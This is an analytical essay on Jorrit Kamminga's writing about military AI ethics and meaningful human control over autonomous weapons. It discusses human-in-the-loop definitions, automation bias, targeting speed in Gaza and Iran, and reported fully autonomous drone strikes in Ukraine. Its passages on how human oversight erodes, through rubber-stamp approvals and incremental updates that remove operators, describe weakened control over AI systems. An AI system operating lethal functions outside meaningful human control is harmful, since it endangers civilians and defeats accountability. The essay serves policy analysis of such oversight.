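# Jorrit Kamminga on meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

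## Kamminga's background and the debate on human control before 2022

Jorrit Kamminga (born 1976) is a Dutch political scientist who writes about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) in defence. In 2021 he joined RAIN, a Virginia research firm that covers military AI, as director of its ethics division. Two of his articles are relevant to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. In *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile*, Kamminga (2022) argued that the military push for speed crowds out moral care. The next year, in *Ukraine: A Living Lab for AI Warfare*, he and Robin Fontes, a retired US Army general, described the war in Ukraine as a laboratory for AI warfare. Kamminga offers an explanation of why armed forces that endorse ethical principles may fail to act on them, but neither article contains a theory of how people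 should control weapons. The 2022 essay mentions "meaningful human control", the best-known name for the demand that people keep control of weapons, only once and does not define it.

Kamminga studied conflict and development before he turned to autonomous weapons. His 2014 doctorate in international relations, from the University of Valencia, was on alternative livelihoods in countries that produce illicit drugs. He worked in Kabul, Kandahar and Lashkar Gah for the International Council on Security and Development, a think tank, and did research for the UN drugs office and the Dutch foreign ministry. He spent more than six years at the aid organisation Oxfam. From 2012 to 2023 he was also an associate fellow at Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations. Afghanistan and Colombia feature in nearly all of this work, and in 2021 he published a Dutch book on the Netherlands'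 twenty years in Afghanistan.

In a June press release, RAIN Research Group (2022) marketed its reports to start-ups, venture capital firms, analysts and national security executives. Kamminga was lead author of one report, a map of 500 people who shape military AI in the United States. A companion volume covered 40 venture capital firms and 150 investor-backed companies. In RAIN Research Group's July release, he described the ethics division as a service that helps clients "prepare for the impact of new regulation". His employer therefore sold research to the industry whose ethics he was writing about. There is no sign that this influenced his argument, and his 2022 complaint that everyone is in too much of a hurry would not obviously appeal to venture capitalists.

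RAIN also advertised ethics primers and 60-second videos, but searches found none of them. Kamminga's listed articles for the Clingendael Spectator are all about Afghanistan or Colombia. Any account of his views on autonomous weapons therefore has to rely on the two articles.

### Meaningful human control

Public debate over autonomous weapons intensified in 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons and Human Rights Watch published a report against "killer robots". In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, focused the debate on the narrower question of what human control would have to consist of. The British government had given assurances that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 proposed that this control should at least be "meaningful". The word is meant to exclude cases where someone takes part in an attack without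 deciding anything, for example by pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

Some critics regard the call for meaningful human control as a retreat. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* says that campaigners first wanted a total ban, then a ban on offensive systems only, and finally settled for meaningful human control. That account is too simple, since Article 36 was using the phrase near the start of the campaign. A ban and a requirement for meaningful human control are also compatible, because requiring such control over every attack bans any weapon that cannot be used that way.

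Suppose a crew launches a drone to search an area for an hour and attack any armoured vehicle it recognises. If the drone sends back a picture and waits for approval before each attack, a person is *in the loop*. If it attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, the operator is *on the loop*. If nobody can approve or stop an attack after launch, people are *out of the loop*. The last two arrangements normally count as autonomous. Esther Chavannes, an analyst at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, classes human-supervised weapons as autonomous in an article carried by the centre, and so does the Pentagon in the definition that Heller (2023) quotes.

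The loop labels locate the person and not much else. An operator in the loop who approves a target every ninety seconds may hardly be looking. A crew that fires a missile with no recall at a lone warship in open sea may know everything it needs to know. The point of "meaningful" was to get at that difference, and the fullest early attempt came from Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. Heather Roff was then at Arizona State University and Richard Moyes at Article 36, and they wrote the paper for a meeting of experts in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons. They listed four elements, which come out roughly like this for the drone:

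- The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The crew has to know what the drone will treat as an armoured vehicle, and how often it takes a tractor for one.
- The user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the way the technology works and the context of use. That includes who lives in the area and who is likely to drive through it in the next hour.
- A person must act in time and must have the potential to intervene in time. Launching on a day-old picture of the area fails this test, and a drone that nobody can recall is hard to square with it.
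- Someone must be accountable, "to a certain standard". If the drone hits a school bus, there has to be a person who can properly answer for it.

Roff and Moyes wanted this control to apply before, during and after an attack. They wanted it at the tactical level, over individual attacks, as well as at higher levels, so a general's approval of a whole campaign would not be enough.

A year earlier, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre had reached a different list by looking at how people use existing weapons. Their paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), identified three essential components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that what they are doing is lawful; and the weapon has been properly designed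 and tested, and its operators properly trained. Much of this overlaps with Roff and Moyes, but none of the three components is a power to intervene after launch. A crew that studied the area carefully, knew its drone well and then let it go for an hour with no recall could satisfy Horowitz and Scharre's criteria but would have trouble satisfying Roff and Moyes's.

So two careful definitions, a year apart, lead to different conclusions about the drone. Roff and Moyes wrote that such disagreement had lasted because people had left the particulars of the concept open "so as to foster conversation and agreement". As diplomacy, this worked up to a point. In August 2018 the CCW's expert group adopted a guiding principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force. According to *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary published by the European Society of International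 Law, the consensus went no further. Even supporters of meaningful human control had not agreed on what made control meaningful.

The same argument took place on a smaller scale in the Netherlands, Kamminga's own country. In October 2015 two Dutch government advisory bodies published a joint report on autonomous weapons with "the need for meaningful human control" in its title. The cabinet replied in March 2016. In questions recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, GreenLeft members objected that the government was wrong to support weapons with control "in the wider loop". Under this form of control, people choose the target area, the weapon and the moment, but need not supervise what happens after launch. Both sides could say they supported meaningful human control, but they disagreed about whether it had to continue while the weapon was in the air.

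### The American, British and NATO formulas

The United States never adopted "meaningful human control" as its standard. The Pentagon's directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within the weapon. They add that human judgment does not require manual control.

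For the drone, this makes the launch the main point of human control. The commander decides that the area, the hour and the type of target are acceptable. The operator must be trained and understand what the drone can and cannot do. The drone must have passed realistic tests, and if it cannot complete its attacks within the time the commander intended, it must break off or ask for further input. The formula does not require anyone to approve each attack or to watch.

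The American formula and meaningful human control would both permit a launch if the area is empty desert, the targets are tanks and the link to the drone works. They differ if, for example, the area includes a road with mixed traffic and the drone loses contact after ten minutes. On the Roff and Moyes list, the loss of contact is a defect in control whatever the commander thought beforehand, while under the American formula it is one more thing for the commander to weigh. The American formula is easier for a military to accept, and there is a sound argument for it, because jamming is common and an enemy can use it to disable a weapon that needs a constant link. But outsiders have very little to check the formula against, because "appropriate" means whatever the responsible officers and officials thought appropriate.

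The British government moved from human control, which it had promised a decade before, towards the looser idea of human involvement. Its policy of June 2022 called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could provide this by supervising in real time or by exercising control beforehand, setting the limits within which the weapon operates. A British operator might therefore have to watch the drone for the full hour over a town, but only have to set its search area and target type over the desert.

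NATO has no formula specific to autonomous weapons, but in October 2021 it adopted general principles for military AI, which cover maintenance software as well as drones. Kamminga traces these, and the similar British ones, to the influence of five principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. Galliott (2022) lists the American principles in *Taming the Killer Robot*: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" here involves "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase that resembles the wording of the weapons directive but applies to the conduct of staff who build and use any AI system. "Governable" means that people can neutralise a system when it shows unintended behaviour. NATO's version adds that clear human responsibility must apply. The drone's operator would then need a way to shut it down if it behaved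 in unintended ways, and someone would have to be identified as responsible for the mission. The principles do not specify whether the operator must look at each target before the drone attacks it.

### What the laws of war require of an attacker

All of these formulas build on international humanitarian law, which already governs every attack with any weapon. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out the rules on attacks most fully. Three duties matter most.

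*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. The drone must be able to tell a tank from a tractor and also recognize surrender. A tank crew that has climbed out with its hands up is no longer a lawful target, though the tank looks the same.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for weighing the two. Destroying a tank on its way to relieve a besieged unit brings a greater military advantage than destroying the same tank broken down behind the lines, but a drone's sensors may not detect the difference.

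*Precautions* are the practical steps of checking that the target is what it seems, choosing the means and timing that spare civilians most, warning people where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive.

Many lawyers think these duties presuppose a human decision, for three reasons. The protocol addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which in 1977 could only mean people. Deciding what is "excessive" requires a value judgment that no measurement can settle. And the duty to call off an attack has no effect unless somebody can notice that circumstances have changed. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) gives the Red Cross position that human control must be maintained, both to comply with the law and on ethical grounds. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful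 human control* warns that without such control, people might come to read the law itself in ways that "erode civilian protection". This could happen if an hour of searching and striking counted as one attack, because one decision at the start would then cover all of it, and the legal test that used to apply to each strike would apply only once.

Putting a person back in the loop does not automatically solve this problem. Mitt Regan, a law professor whose views appear in the talk handout *Autonomous Weapons*, points to automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to what a machine recommends. An operator who approves everything the drone proposes is formally in the loop but exercises no real control.

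Other scholars deny that these duties create a general need for human control. Heller disputes the claim that machines could never comply with humanitarian law, arguing partly that critics compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and never acts out of fear or anger. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, an article in the journal Ethik und Militär, argues more narrowly. It accepts that an unreliable weapon threatens distinction, but concludes that this restricts how, when and where armed forces may use it and does not support a blanket verdict on autonomous weapons as a class. Both arguments have force against anyone who says that machines will always be worse at recognising targets, an empirical claim that is a risky basis for a legal position.

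They have less force against the argument based on who holds the duty. The American government and its critics agree that the law binds people, not weapons. American officials infer that the drone need not make any legal judgment, as long as the commander can lawfully launch it on the information available. The critics infer that the commander must stay able to make those judgments for as long as the drone can still attack. They disagree about how far ahead a person can decide. That question hardly arises for a missile with a flight time of thirty seconds, but it is most of the dispute when a drone is in its fifty-fifth minute of flight, over a road that was empty at launch.

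## The 2022 essay: military speed against ethical care

In *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile*, Kamminga argues that armed forces treat the ethics of AI as an afterthought because they are in a race. He attributes the hurry to the way the US military buys technology and to fear of China and Russia. Over the previous decade, US military procurement had taken on the habits of Silicon Valley, with quick prototypes, constant software updates and products from venture-backed start-ups. A government that believes it will lose a war unless it adopts AI first sees any check that takes time as a danger to the country. Ethics then becomes "little more than a by-product of fears" about rivals and defeat, and the expectation of AI warfare fulfils itself as every side prepares for it.

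Kamminga calls what gets lost "ethical due care". He doesn't define the term closely, but he wants AI systems to be fair, unbiased and transparent as well as safe and reliable, and to cause no unintentional or disproportionate harm. If a start-up updates its target-recognition software every week, for example, but a proper test against civilian vehicles takes a month, either the updates wait or some go out untested. On Kamminga's account, both the buying culture and the fear of rivals encourage developers to release updates untested.

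His evidence is mostly official language. The British defence AI strategy of June 2022 promised to "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI, which in his view weakens ethical principles from the start. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the country to do better against China, and putting ethical checks in order first was not its core recommendation. He finds no ethics in the military's favourite visions of future war, among them hyperwar, John Allen and Amir Husain's term for AI-run warfare with little or no human decision-making. These examples are decent evidence of what officials put first but weaker evidence of what happens to actual weapons, because Kamminga names no system that the Pentagon fielded without a check it needed.

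### Four roles for the Pentagon's principles

When Kamminga wrote the essay, about 30 countries wanted a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. But no credible text existed, and the biggest military powers preferred guidelines, more research or the status quo. That left voluntary principles, chiefly the five that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020. Kamminga sees four roles these principles could play.

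They could be a stopgap until there are binding laws. Such laws might partly resolve the conflict between speed and care, but they would take years to pass and would still need enforcement. Kamminga also saw no political or bureaucratic will to start the process.

They could also replace regulation, or even support calls for less of it. Kamminga knows that critics call such self-regulation "ethics-washing", but he thinks it has some value because a public promise gives outsiders something to hold the Pentagon to.

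The Pentagon could also insist that its suppliers provide trustworthy and explainable AI, meaning systems whose outputs people can trace to reasons. Kamminga names four firms that offered tools for this, but he doubts that explainability can become a legal requirement while researchers are still working out what it is. Even a fully explainable system might behave badly on a complicated battlefield.

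In 2026 the Pentagon demanded a contract that would permit "any lawful use" of the AI company Anthropic's models, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer published that year by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. The dispute fits Kamminga's broader argument better than it fits his picture of the military as a strict customer with lax suppliers, since the Pentagon treated a supplier's limits as an obstacle.

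Finally, the principles could be a model for other countries. NATO and Britain had already adopted similar ones, and states that buy allied technology might have to accept the ethical principles that come with it. Kamminga himself asks what a moral high ground is worth with Russian tanks at the door. He answers that governments should present ethics as part of their country's core values, worth having whatever China or Russia does. This might persuade voters in peacetime, but it doesn't help a commander under attack decide what to give up.

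All four roles depend on someone putting the principles into practice. Kamminga overstates his case when he complains that the Pentagon had made no public statements about implementation, since a Department of Defense memo of May 2021 on implementing responsible AI had reaffirmed the principles for the design, development, deployment and use of AI. He does credit the guidelines published in November 2021 by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. The memo does not settle his doubt about whether guidelines can close the gap between speed and care.

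### Where the five principles call for human judgment

The announcement of February 2020, the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, followed 15 months of consultation and covers both combat and non-combat uses. In substance, the five principles are:

- **Responsible.** Personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
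- **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** The relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- **Reliable.** Each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
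- **Governable.** The department designs AI so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and keeps the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

Only the first principle mentions human judgment. Traceability supports that judgment, because nobody can judge the output of a system they do not understand. Governability adds an off switch but does not specify who operates it.

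The same announcement also illustrates Kamminga's complaint. Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, said in it that the United States and its allies "must accelerate the adoption of AI" to prevail on future battlefields.

### Human control and human choice

Kamminga mentions meaningful human control only once in the essay, near the end, where he recommends building a group of like-minded countries that extends beyond NATO. He admits that this will be hard, citing the divisions over lethal autonomous weapons, but adds that the debate also shows "much common ground, for example relating to the principle of meaningful human control". He then moves on to soft power.

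Kamminga presents "meaningful human control" as an example of agreement within a divided debate, though how much states agreed on is a separate question. He doesn't define the term, give a test for it, or say how much human involvement it requires. The essay doesn't settle whether he would accept a drone that searches an area for an hour and attacks without further approval.

Kamminga argues that neither technical fixes nor international law will be enough, and that the only hope lies in people. In his view, building ethical principles into AI from the start "only gets us halfway", and people still have to decide where to draw the line on AI in defence.

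Kamminga is asking societies to choose which military uses of AI to accept, whereas meaningful human control concerns what a commander or operator knows and can do in an attack. A parliament could set careful limits on autonomous weapons and still permit some that nobody can recall, while an air force under no such limits could, in practice, have its officers study every target.

The appeal to choice also fits awkwardly with Kamminga's argument that geopolitical rivalry will keep preventing governments from dealing with AI ethics. He does not explain who could choose differently, or why they would. Law is also one of the main ways people record such a choice. He is right that a treaty would not be a "silver bullet", but if no law sets a limit, the next government can change it.

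### Accountability without an enforcer

Kamminga treats accountability as a matter between the Pentagon and the public. He writes that the department, by publishing its principles, arguably forced itself to report on progress and to answer for any failure to follow them. But he says the trend is towards principles "without enforcement or compliance authorities". The Pentagon therefore owes an explanation if it departs from its principles, but no one is responsible for demanding one. The main sanction is embarrassment, which works poorly in a field where, as Kamminga notes, governments tell parliaments and citizens little.

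This account concerns institutions and offers no way to decide whether the operator, the commander, the programmer or nobody is to blame if a drone hits a school bus. The wording of the principles does not help much either. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that drafted them, proposed that people remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as their development, deployment and use, but the Pentagon left out "outcomes". The essay also does not analyse international humanitarian law. Kamminga's remark that AI should cause no disproportionate harm echoes the rule of proportionality, but he does not discuss what the rule requires or whether a machine could follow it.

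### How long an approval takes

Kamminga's essay mostly discusses the speed of buying and building, and touches on the speed of combat only through ideas such as hyperwar. Weapons can act quickly in combat without being rushed into service by start-ups, as with the guns that navies have used for decades to fire automatically on incoming missiles. But a shortage of time would affect human control most directly in combat.

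In a simple example, which is not Kamminga's, an operator who has to approve 60 targets an hour has one minute for each. That might be enough to look at a recent image and check a map for a clinic next door. At 600 an hour, the operator has six seconds, enough to read a label and press a button. The formal arrangement is the same at both speeds, because a person in the loop still approves every attack. Ten operators sharing the 600 targets would each have a minute again, so a faster pace reduces the time for judgment only if staffing fails to keep up.

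The US Army has aimed to do more with far fewer people. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) described how the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence feeds, flags possible targets and helps users match weapons to them. With it, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. The ultimate goal, in a passage quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, was to help a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds per decision, or 20 people would have 72 seconds each if they split the work evenly and did nothing else. Not every tactical decision is a strike.

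The United States used the system at scale in the war it began against Iran in February 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to White House figures cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reported that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. That is one target every three to five minutes for the whole force, with many people working in parallel, so the pace is not evidence that anyone approved a strike in six seconds.

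It is harder to establish what officers did with their time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to a July 2026 report by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the degree of human oversight remained unclear. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, says that such an assurance is not sufficient, because the public also needs to know whether there was enough time to decide. GZERO Media (2026) reported her description of an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is one soldier's experience, but a requirement for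 human approval should prevent such uninformed acceptance.

The best-known figure for review time comes from Gaza, where Israel used a system called Lavender to score Palestinian men as suspected fighters. Csernatoni (2026), in *The Fog of AI War*, cites reports that Israeli analysts spent an average of twenty seconds on each of its recommendations, largely to confirm that the target was male. She concludes that at this speed oversight is too often "procedurally present but substantively empty". But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike are probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If so, the decisive human judgment came earlier, when commanders chose how much doubt about a man's identity to allow.

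Kahn and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on the question with a military sample. In May 2025 they asked 236 West Point cadets to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

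In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice much more often, in about 44% and 45% of trials.

This counts against the idea that anyone with seven seconds and a machine that appears confident will simply agree with it. It is weaker evidence about 600 approvals an hour, because the cadets did ten short rounds rather than a long shift, and they compared shapes without having to think about who was standing near the aircraft. The design also did not isolate the effect of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, tested this directly. It found that time pressure did not make people defer to wrong advice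 more often, but their performance suffered more when they did defer.

More time helps only if people use it to consult sources other than the machine's own inputs. On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare recounts that, according to a preliminary military assessment, American maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Officials blamed human error, and it is unclear whether AI played any part. Studying the same map for an hour would have given an officer no more reason to object than glancing at it, but checking a recent photograph might have.

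### The case for speed

Kamminga says little about how speed can save lives. If a ballistic missile is heading for a city, a careful human review may take so long that the people it is meant to protect die. Csernatoni, who wants some targeting to stay slow, accepts that AI can coordinate air defences fast enough to stop such missiles. She also says that a new American attack drone is more precise and causes less civilian harm than the Iranian model it copies.

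Precision matters because the alternative to an autonomous weapon is often a less precise weapon rather than a more careful person. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that might mistake construction vehicles for tanks. Using it could still be lawful if the tanks are important enough targets, the expected civilian harm is not excessive and no available weapon can better distinguish military from civilian targets. If the weapon were banned, the commander might have only artillery, which is less precise.

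Human review can also make things worse. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Some military researchers conclude that control over each action is the wrong goal. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that direct human control cancels the advantage of fast machines, and proposes that people command the mission while machines carry out the details. This keeps the speed, but people then make most of their judgments before they know what the machine will encounter.

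A less drastic option is to let machines save time on everything except the judgment. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, telling an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software does the collecting, the same people could examine each target for much longer. CSIS therefore holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgment. But it reports a tenfold increase in the number of targets that US forces could strike in a day and a hundredfold cut in staff, neither of which gives an analyst more time per target. Commanders could have used some of the gain for longer reviews instead of more targets, and the pressures Kamminga describes would affect that choice.

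The case for speed is therefore strongest when the enemy's actions limit the time to respond, as with an incoming missile. It is much weaker for attacking a building that has stood in the same place for years, because the check can happen before the war starts.

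## The 2023 article: Ukraine as a testing ground for AI weapons

*Ukraine: A Living Lab for AI Warfare*, a commentary Kamminga wrote with Robin Fontes for the American magazine National Defense, is about a war already under way, whereas his 2022 essay was about officials hurrying because they feared a future one. Fontes had recently been deputy commanding general for operations at US Army Cyber Command, and the article covers data and software much more than ethics. One listing dates it to 2024, but it must be about a year older, because OODA Loop's *Ukraine is a Master Class in Cyber Defense* quoted it at length in the run-up to an expected Russian offensive in spring 2023.

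Newspapers were then calling Ukraine the first full-scale drone war, and commentators expected fully autonomous weapons to follow soon. Fontes and Kamminga replied that "a drone war, however, is not immediately an AI war". A pilot needs no AI to steer a quadcopter by video link and drop a grenade from it, and AI also has uses that don't involve drones, such as analysing satellite pictures. They answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI had changed the character of war. They thought Ukraine was a laboratory for the next form of warfare, where armies and companies adapted AI systems for immediate use.

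### Four visions of future war

Fontes and Kamminga compared the war with four concepts of future warfare. Their descriptions specify the human role in only two of them.

In hyperwar, which Kamminga's essay had also mentioned, people have little or nothing to decide. In algorithmic warfare, a term the article credits to former deputy defence secretary Robert Work and others, autonomous systems and weapons choose their own course of action as the situation changes. People would presumably still set the aims and deploy the weapons, but would not approve each attack.

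Mosaic warfare, a concept from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, combines conventional forces with uncrewed systems. Software-defined warfare, a concept from the CIA's technology chief Nand Mulchandani and the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan, makes software the crucial part of a country's defences. An army could use either approach whether or not a person approves each strike.

People also use the labels loosely. *Prototype warfare* (2022) cites the April 2017 memo in which the Pentagon set up Project Maven as an "Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team". Maven's software flags targets for people to consider, a much more modest arrangement than the one Fontes and Kamminga call algorithmic warfare.

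According to the article, the four visions share a networked battlefield on which data moves at the speed of light between sensors, weapons and everything else an army has deployed. Such a network can include a person who approves attacks, but they will probably be its slowest part. Like Kamminga's essay, the article attributes part of the appeal of such visions to fear of rivals.

### Where the authors found AI in use

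The use of AI in Ukraine fell short of all four visions. The most widespread use that Fontes and Kamminga found was in geospatial intelligence, which means working out what is where. Software recognised objects in satellite images and identified where people had taken photographs posted on social media. Neural networks combined pictures from the ground with drone video and satellite imagery.

Foreign companies, mostly American, did much of this work. Palantir supplied software for following troop movements and assessing damage, while Planet Labs, BlackSky and Maxar supplied satellite images, some of which reached Ukrainian forces almost immediately. From March 2022, Ukraine's defence ministry used Clearview AI's facial recognition to identify dead soldiers and Russian attackers. Primer used AI to analyse unencrypted Russian radio traffic, and its system needed retraining to recognise soldiers'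 slang for weapons. An article that CNAS (2023) excerpted in July describes AI in intelligence work the same way, but partly in the same words, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

Errors in this kind of software can kill people, since a commander who receives a false position may shell it, though a person still decides whether to fire.

The article is less clear about weapons. It says that drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving on a target, have "AI-enhanced autonomous capabilities in flight, targeting, and firing". These functions affect human control in very different ways. Software that keeps a drone on course when satellite navigation fails does not select targets. Software that follows a tank the pilot has picked takes over the aiming. A drone is an autonomous weapon system only if it finds the tank and attacks it without further human action. Fontes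 and Kamminga do not say which kind of "targeting" they mean, so their evidence supports the claim that weapons had some autonomy, but not that drones were choosing whom to kill.

### How a long war improves the software

The 2023 article argues that Ukraine matters mainly because AI systems improve with use in a way that conventional weapons do not. The longer armies deploy them, the more data developers can collect to improve them. Artillery shells do not become more accurate as gunners fire more of them, but a drone's recognition software can if crews send back their video, people label what it shows, and engineers retrain the software and send the new version to the front.

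Later sources describe much of this process. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, described OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit that gathers video from more than 15,000 frontline drone crews. Its founder said it had collected 2 million hours of footage since 2022 for training AI. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found that company engineers worked in workshops and repair vans near the front, where they could watch their systems perform and fix them quickly.

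Foreign companies can now use the same process. Autonomy Global's *Ukraine War Becomes Live Test Bed for AI-Enabled Autonomous Weapons* describes "Test in Ukraine", a scheme the government launched in July 2025. Manufacturers train Ukrainian units remotely, the units use the weapons against Russian forces, and the manufacturers receive performance data. Project Ploughshares' *Ukraine’s battle-tested tech* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, who also used the laboratory comparison when he said he wanted Ukraine to be "the world's tech R&D lab".

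However, more data does not guarantee a lasting advantage. Ukrainian defence executives told CSIS that Russian forces once needed a month or more to adapt to a new Ukrainian technology and now sometimes need two or three days. Footage of last month's vehicles is less useful if the enemy has since changed how it hides them. As Fontes and Kamminga noted, other countries were also reluctant to give Ukraine their most advanced systems, partly for fear that they would fall into the wrong hands, so Ukraine was not testing the best AI available.

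The article ends on a "tragic paradox". While people die in the war, AI systems are trained on real data from it, "not to stop the suffering and end the war", but to fight the next one better. This criticism is unfair to Ukrainian engineers, who are trying to help their army survive this war. It better fits foreign manufacturers, who get combat data for weapons they can sell elsewhere. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Ukraine Is the World’s Defense Innovation Lab* (2026), an opinion piece, lists China, Iran, North Korea and Russia among the states learning from the war, and argues that the United States has too few people on the ground to keep up.

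### What gradual improvement could mean for human control

Fontes and Kamminga do not discuss human control in the long text that OODA Loop reproduces. They mention, without elaborating, that the media have treated loitering munitions as a source of "ethical and legal concerns". Their account of how AI improves has a consequence for control, though this is an inference that neither author draws in the article.

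Suppose a Ukrainian unit starts with a drone that a pilot flies by hand. Russian jamming cuts the link in the last few hundred metres, so engineers add software that stays locked on the vehicle the pilot has chosen. Next they let the software outline likely vehicles on the pilot's screen, because tired pilots miss things. Pilots nearly always accept the outlines. After a few months of good results, an update lets the drone attack an outlined vehicle by itself if the link fails before the pilot has chosen one.

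Each update solves a real problem, and the unit never receives a new weapon that somebody has to approve. Yet the last update takes people out of the loop whenever the link fails. If autonomy grows in this way, there may be no point at which a minister, a parliament or even a commander has to decide how much control people should keep. Ukraine's rules would not have required that decision either, since according to CSIS the government had chosen not to regulate military AI.

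One could object that the last update isn't small, because someone has to write code that permits an attack without a pilot's choice, and someone has to switch it on. The first reported use of such a weapon in Ukraine at least partly supports this objection.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Matthew Sparkes reported in New Scientist that a Ukrainian manufacturer had confirmed a battlefield test of fully autonomous drones two years earlier. According to the summary of his report in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. A second Small Wars Journal article, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. It adds that the drones killed without human oversight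 once switched to "Terminator mode".

The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said of the selected area, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. On this account, people chose only the place and time, which puts them out of the loop by any definition. But the account comes from the industry that makes the drones, and Small Wars Journal treats it as reported rather than confirmed.

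Under the instruction to destroy everything, only the choice of area protected people who were not lawful targets. That gives little protection to soldiers who want to surrender. A Russian prisoner quoted in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* said he had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. A soldier in that position may have nobody to surrender to except a drone, and a drone set to destroy whatever it finds would still attack him.

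The special mode and one-off test suggest that somebody deliberately decided to remove the operator, rather than this being one more unnoticed update. But the public learned of the test two years later, too late to debate whether to run it. The inference from Fontes and Kamminga's article may therefore need adjusting, since there can be a clear moment of decision that only a company and a military unit know about. Such a decision can also be to keep the operator. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the manufacturer's next project, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, still requires a person at the last step.

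### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been autonomous. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

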